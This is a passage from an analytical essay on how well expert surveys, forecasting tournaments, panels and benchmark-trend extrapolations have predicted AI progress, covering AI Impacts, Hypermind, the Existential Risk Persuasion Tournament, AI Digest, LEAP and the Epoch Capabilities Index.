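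The gap could be a pure framing effect, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same event. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that "every task" did not bring to mind. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and management came fourth with 49. Respondents therefore expected AI to struggle longest with jobs that involve a lot of abstract reasoning or orchestration.

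Respondents may also have taken the questions to be about different events. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so people who feared a war or a collapse in research might have given later dates for full automation. Some may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a "task". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues also call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. A respondent might believe that AI could do each task in a manager's day but could not decide which to do, hand out the work and combine the results. That person would give a later date for full automation because occupations also require orchestration.

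Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. A future survey could test the explanations by adding the assumption about science to both questions, or by leaving out the list of occupations for half the respondents. Anyone who quotes only the HLMI date is choosing the earlier answer. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reposts an announcement in which Grace admitted that the headline figure for 2022 "biasedly" left out the full-automation answers.

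### Asking for a year or for a probability

The team also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. In 2023, respondents who estimated years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. Those who estimated probabilities gave it an even chance of arriving within 34 years, by 2057.

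The earlier rounds had shown the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. They weight the two equally, so the published date of 2047 combines estimates from two groups that were 17 years apart. That gap is larger than the shift in the published date from the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey. Because every round used both forms, changes between rounds are more informative than any single date.

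### What happened to the milestones

Predictions about specific tasks are easier to check. Respondents predicted when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A task can count as feasible before anyone has done it, so it is hard to say that a task is not yet feasible. The table shows the 2023 predictions for the tasks closest to abstract reasoning and orchestration.

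| Milestone | 50% chance by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2033 or earlier | Reached, since AI has solved much harder problems |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | Reached for problems that people pose; unclear for theorems that AI must think of itself |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |
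| Explore a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | 2035 | Unclear |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | Unclear |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Unclear |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model without help | 2028 or earlier | Probably reached |
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Probably reached, but unclear whether the result would be safe to use |

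The mathematical predictions were far too late. The survey had a question about the Putnam but none about school olympiads. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

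In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares these results with the AI Impacts round of December 2024, in which the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. That is four years later than the date from 2023, though the two figures may have been calculated differently. Researchers seem to have become slightly more pessimistic on this question less than two years before AI succeeded, although the subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 round, ends "sooner than we thought".

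The surveyed researchers also got the order of milestones wrong, expecting AI to replicate machine learning papers first, then write good ones, then prove publishable theorems, and finally solve famous open problems. AI solved such problems while it was still unclear whether it could replicate or write good machine learning papers. One likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof, but people have to judge whether a paper is good.

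AI contributes to machine learning research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. But AI could produce that acceleration by writing code and running experiments for human researchers, without being able to take a paper from idea to publication. Lifland and colleagues expected an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, so in their view it had not arrived by November 2026.

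Every 2023 forecast in the table with a known year falls after 2026, so none of those milestones could be late yet. The three mathematical successes may also reflect a single advance. There is strong evidence that AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they underestimated progress in research and large software projects.

### The record of older predictions

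Earlier reviewers mostly worried about the opposite error. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. They found little difference between experts' predictions and other people's, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University made a similar argument about the AI Impacts surveys, saying in BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5 probability of human extinction* that surveys of AI experts lack a good track record. The article also cites a 2012 study that found experts no more accurate than the public over the long term.

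Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought people exaggerate how often AI researchers have been overconfident. The most extreme optimism lasted from about 1956 to 1973, and even then many researchers expected a long wait. The best-known predictions came from people who chose to make them publicly and who may have been more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts reduces this problem by writing to every author it can reach, but its respondents' forecasts of progress in mathematics were still off by more than two decades. The older record is a reason to doubt experts' dates, but it does not justify adding years to them.

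### Objections to the surveys

Most researchers AI Impacts contacts never reply, and their views may differ from those of the researchers who do. Grace (2024) summarized the 2023 results in a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and a reader suggested that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. With a 15% response rate, the potential error is large. If respondents gave an event a 50% chance on average and everyone else would have given it 30%, the average across all the researchers contacted would be 33%.

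In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the HLMI date slightly earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility of the opposite bias, toward researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace's most convincing check uses the question about the risk of human extinction, where the median answer was 5% both among all respondents and among those who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable AI. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers replying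 in greater numbers, but it is only weak evidence that the dates are unbiased.

A second complaint is that AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, which Grace and colleagues accept. In 2023, 196 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of an event happening within 10 years than within 20, and the team removed those answers. Grace and colleagues argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, and Grace adds in the FAQ that governments have to act on guesses about AI in any case. Averaging helps when some people guess too early and others too late, but it can't correct an error that most of them share, as they apparently did on open mathematical problems.

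Critics also point to inconsistent answers, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, introduced the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". The AI Impacts team found many of these contradictions itself by deliberately asking similar questions in different ways and publishing all the answers. This supports the survey's honesty but doesn't make its dates more reliable. Grace and colleagues concede that if small changes in wording change the answers so much, even the average answer to a question may be a poor guide to the truth.

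The researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree with one another. Their individual HLMI forecasts in 2023 varied widely, but only 10% of those asked thought they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher. Experts on a separate panel, LEAP, were just as divided in 2025. A quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

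## Tournaments, expert panels and yearly forecasting surveys

Most dates in the AI Impacts surveys are too far off to check yet. Forecasters in tournaments, standing panels and yearly surveys also predict figures that can be checked sooner, such as the best score on a given benchmark on a given date. They greatly underestimated the 2022 results, came close on most benchmarks in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 had already been too cautious on several questions about that year.

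### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. MATH consists of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate exams. The other two tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool a model. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI system would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

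| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their predictions. They expected it to reach 52% in June 2025, but it almost reached that level in the first ten months.

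Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score, made with software that didn't have that limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

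The size of the MATH error depended on a single day. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on June 30, the day the question closed. If they had published on July 1, the official result would have been about 7%, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the forecasters' 12.7%. The forecasters would still have been wrong about how soon a jump could come, but that year's scores would not have shown it.

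Forecasters did better the following year, though not on every platform. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva's release. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MATH result also fell within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but they badly underestimated MMLU again. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would give about 74%.

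Readers of Steinhardt's post raised two further difficulties with benchmark forecasts. One noted that GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH soon afterward when it could run code, but the contest's rules excluded calculators, so that score would not have counted. Another had declined to forecast MMLU in two competitions because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. So a forecast of next year's best score is partly a guess about results a company already has.

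### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as superforecasters, who were selected for their unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and specialists in risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

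The AI results again came as a surprise. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
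| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, although the experts gave the event almost four times the probability. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly, with a penalty of 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

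The olympiad question exaggerates how badly the forecasters did. They had to predict the year AI would win gold, so the Institute could score their answers in 2025 only because AI had succeeded. The questions about benchmark scores in 2024 avoid this problem because they could be scored on a fixed date whatever the result.

The benchmark percentages, however, should be compared with 50%. They appear to be the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these average 50%, because results should land in the upper half of the forecast distribution as often as in the lower half. By that standard, the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was good, and their other two benchmark forecasts were somewhat low. The superforecasters' 9.3% and 7.2% mean that the results fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

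In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they learned of Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage but still expected less progress than the experts did.

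AI was only one subject of the tournament, and across all 38 questions the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

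The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for the MATH benchmark. The participants expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

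The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The accuracy scores cover only 38 questions, so they reflect a good deal of luck, which would hide a modest relationship. Still, the tournament gives no reason to favor the forecasts of human-level AI made by those who did best on the MATH question. More of its questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Having a single judge makes the question easy to settle, but the answer will depend on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

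### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI, recruited 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, mostly through the newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes them as fairly junior and unusually convinced that powerful AI would come soon. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the 2023 AI Impacts respondents collectively gave it a 50% chance by 2047.

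| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

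The second set of starting scores comes from OpenAI's o3, whose results appeared while people were still answering. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by AI Futures Project, which also helped analyze the survey, reports that 275 of the 413 people in the ranking answered after o3. For most of them, the FrontierMath forecast meant predicting a rise from 24% to 40%, which is much less bold than predicting a rise from 2%.

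The forecasters' advantage over a prediction of no change varied widely. On OSWorld, their forecast was 13 points too low, while a prediction of no change would have been 48 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecast was 7 points too high, while repeating o3's score would have been only 9 points too low. Those who overshot on SWE-bench argued that companies work hard to raise their scores on it, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start climbing. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and is unsure why progress stopped short of 90%. It found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one model it tested.

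The RE-Bench forecast looks almost perfect, but the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, which would make the forecast an underestimate. Some respondents predicted averages above the estimated maximum of 1.82, so they clearly had little idea of how the scoring worked.

The largest error was 20 points, on Cybench. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the few dozen people who explained their answers. Some focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because strong results on hacking tasks would invite scrutiny. Forecasting a published score therefore requires predicting what companies will choose to publish, as well as how the technology will progress.

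A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts, so the forecasters correctly predicted that AI would pass that baseline within a year. Passing it does not mean that AI could replace a research team. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and involve little work in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and much messier problems. The forecasters' success is therefore weak evidence of their ability to predict orchestration.

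Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, nearly half below the actual $30.4 billion. The organizers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from the corrected figure, but many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most.

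The organizers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI did so for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), biological and similar weapons (30%), and model autonomy (65%). The average Brier score of these forecasts was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so that question has no answer.

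People who expected HLMI after 2030, the forecasters' median date, predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. This undermines the naive reading, noted by AI Futures Project, that HLMI is on course for 2030 because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still believe that the tests measure only a small part of what HLMI requires.

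### The 2026 edition

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It stopped taking forecasts on January 25. The questions cover the whole year, so in early December the final scores were still a few weeks away.

One forecaster's experience suggests that some of the 2026 predictions will prove too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made a separate set of predictions in mid-January. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her prediction of the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already seemed clearly too low. Cotra later decided that AI had also disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

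### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Anyone can take part in AI Digest's survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute chose its panelists more deliberately when it began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel has about 1,400 members of the public, 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Monthly surveys, called waves, record what each group believes and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Institute plans to continue them through 2028.

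In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Institute asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a definition with several measurable conditions:

- The system must be commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025.
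- It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

This definition of AGI is more precise than most, and fixing human performance at its 2025 level prevents the standard from rising as people start using better tools. But if a manager's work consists of 100 tasks of equal weight, an AI could qualify without being able to do ten of them, and those ten might include orchestration tasks such as deciding what the team should work on. A footnote to the same report defines AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top performer is a stricter requirement than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

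The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees in this century. Including it makes the chance 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. LEAP's dates also aren't comparable with the HLMI date of 2047, because HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's definition of AGI does neither.

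### How LEAP's near-term forecasts have fared

The same wave also covered METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest for any AI was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' forecast.

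The experts' long-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their short-term one. If the time horizon grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, it doubles about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

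The experts' error was larger on a programming benchmark. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. Todd, a member of the panel, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

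However, as a reader of the Institute's report pointed out, the relevant set contained only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant solving about two. When panelists made their forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, with a standard error of roughly 12 points. Chance could explain some of the difference, but a forecast that AI would take five years to solve as many problems as it soon did still greatly underestimated its progress.

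Todd has compared several other LEAP forecasts with events. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% in December 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Panelists came closer on AI use at work. Most expected AI to assist with about 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

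These comparisons cover only a handful of LEAP's questions, and Todd chose them for an article arguing that people underestimated AI. Many of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040. Scoring all the questions at a fixed date could show whether the panel's errors extend beyond benchmarks and revenue.

The panelists have started to raise their forecasts of AI's effects. In the first and eighth waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effects by 2040 would compare with those of earlier technologies, on a scale from 1 to 10 where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

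### A probability that was really a share of votes

LEAP's first report misstated the answers to a question about the speed of AI progress. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The report presented these figures as the experts' probabilities that each scenario would occur, rather than as forecasts of the panel's choices.

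A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it occurs and 10% if it doesn't. The Institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a third of the panel to choose "rapid", would give almost the same answer.

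Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025). Another Forum writer, titotal, worked through the mathematics and persuaded the Institute to correct the report. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but nobody knows how many respondents understood the question, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

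The wording is unusual because the Institute cannot objectively score a direct probability when people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was "rapid". It can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Asking for both figures would have solved the problem, because the probability would show what each expert believed and the Institute could score the predicted vote. The AGI question is clearer because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but that probability still combines a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will vote.

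Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025. Forecasters who disagree that much about current AI can choose the same scenario for 2030 while expecting very different amounts of progress.

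### Why some forecasts came close

Forecasters can be well calibrated overall and still have missed on AI. According to EconoTimes, a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found good calibration across about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms, in 12 subject areas and over periods from hours to years. A sample that large can hide a serious error about one subject. Suppose 100,000 of the forecasts gave a 10% chance, and that this was accurate for all but 1,000 of them, which concerned AI milestones with a true chance of 50%. Overall, 10.4% of the events would happen, and the forecasters would look almost perfectly calibrated.

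Three explanations for the better results in 2025 are worth comparing: a shorter wait, better-suited participants, and more data about the trend.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Latest score | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind | August 2021 | June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| FrontierMath, AI Digest | Around the start of 2025 | December 2025 | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
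| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), LEAP experts | Late 2025 | 2026 | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | December 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

How far ahead the forecasters were predicting explains little of their error. Hypermind's forecasters looked only ten months ahead and made the largest error in the table, while AI Digest's looked about a year ahead and were nearly exact. The time span probably contributed more to the errors in the 2022 tournament, where the benchmark forecasts were for about two years ahead and the olympiad result was three years away.

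Participants seem to matter more. FrontierMath provides the best comparison because two groups forecast it in the same year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% by December. In August, most LEAP panelists predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026, a year later. The groups may have started from different scores, but LEAP's panelists should have benefited from seeing more recent results. People who subscribe to an AI newsletter may be quicker to notice new results, as the experts may have been with Minerva in 2022. They may also tend to expect fast progress, which was right in 2025 but would have made their forecasts too high in a slow year.

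Accuracy also depended on the data available. In 2021 only a couple of models had published results on MATH, all poor. By July 2022 forecasters had seen Minerva, and both Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted the following year's scores reasonably well. Most of AI Digest's respondents had also just seen o3's jump on FrontierMath. Todd attributes many of his own errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often chose a figure halfway between the older trend and the newer one, but the newer trend continued.

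Low starting scores make benchmark results harder to forecast. On both MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, the best score was about 7% when forecasters predicted that it would roughly double. From that level, even a doubling adds only about seven correct answers per 100 questions. Todd notes that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for some time and then climb quickly. Many new benchmarks start in this range because their developers usually want them to be hard. By the time there are enough results to fit a trend, much of the rise may already have happened.

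Data and attentive participants together probably explain most of the difference, but the five benchmarks provide less evidence than their number suggests because, as Epoch AI notes, their scores tend to rise together. AI Digest's respondents may have made one good judgment about the overall pace in 2025 and received credit for it several times. A visible trend also doesn't help forecasters who don't extend it, as happened with Cybench. To separate the effects of data and participants, organizers could give LEAP's panel and AI Digest's respondents the same questions and past scores on the same day, and include some benchmarks that no model has begun to solve.

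## Extending benchmark trends

A forecaster can fit a curve to past benchmark scores and extend it to a future date instead of asking people for estimates. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. On some benchmarks, these forecasts have been about as accurate as those of AI Digest's respondents. But small choices about the data can move a predicted date by a year, and there is little trend to extend when AI still scores near zero.

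### Fitting the curve

A benchmark score must stay between 0% and 100%, so it can't follow a straight line for long. Scores usually rise slowly while most tasks are too hard, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. To straighten this S-curve, forecasters convert each score p to its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). They fit a line to the logits of the record-setting models, extend it, and convert the result back to a percentage. Some forecasters fit the line against the logarithm of the computing power used in training, but most use the date because companies now rarely publish that figure.

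Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark was 10% in December 2024 and 25% in December 2025. The logit rose by 1.1 in a year, and the forecaster assumes that it will keep rising at that rate:

| December | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2025 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 2026 | 0 | 50% |
| 2027 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 2028 | 2.2 | 90% |

If the human baseline is 85%, which has a logit of 1.7, AI reaches it in July 2028. A straight line through the percentages themselves, rising 15 points a year, would reach 85% in December 2029 and pass 100% a year later.

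If the benchmark has 100 questions and the 2024 model had solved 12 instead of 10, the slope would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 and the date would move to February 2029. If the model had solved only eight, the slope would be 1.3 and the date February 2028. A difference of four questions in the 2024 result thus moves the forecast by a year. The assumed maximum score matters almost as much. If faulty questions limited even a perfect system to 90%, the curve would flatten sooner and wouldn't reach 85% until May 2029.

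### One index from many benchmarks

More data would make the estimated slope more reliable, but a single benchmark provides few useful data points before it saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a longer record by placing many models and benchmarks on one scale. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams. If one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one, the results of a third model that took both make it possible to compare the first two.

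Ho and colleagues assign each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or compute figures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To forecast a particular benchmark, a forecaster first extends the trend in the index and then converts the predicted value to a score. The table does this for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems:

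| ECI of the model | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

If a forecaster expects the best model to reach 150 and it reaches only 145, the ARC-AGI forecast will be 24 points too high and the WeirdML forecast 10 points too high.

On the original scale, where GPT-5 scored about 2.65, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also tested the method on data up to September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose that date as the hardest case. Every model that set a record in the following year was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the earlier data contained none. Their data suggest that the pace of progress roughly doubled around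 April 2024, though in simulations their detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time when there was none.

The index has no natural unit, which makes "twice as fast" hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. Linking benchmarks together also depends on the choice of scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The harder test lowered every system's score by roughly the same amount on the logit scale, but not on the percentage scale.

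A single index also fails for comparing models with people. Average people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores each model and each group of people on four separate abilities. "Fluid Intelligence" is close to abstract reasoning and relies mainly on visual puzzles. "Agentic Capabilities" is close to orchestration and relies mainly on long tasks such as freelance projects and software repairs.

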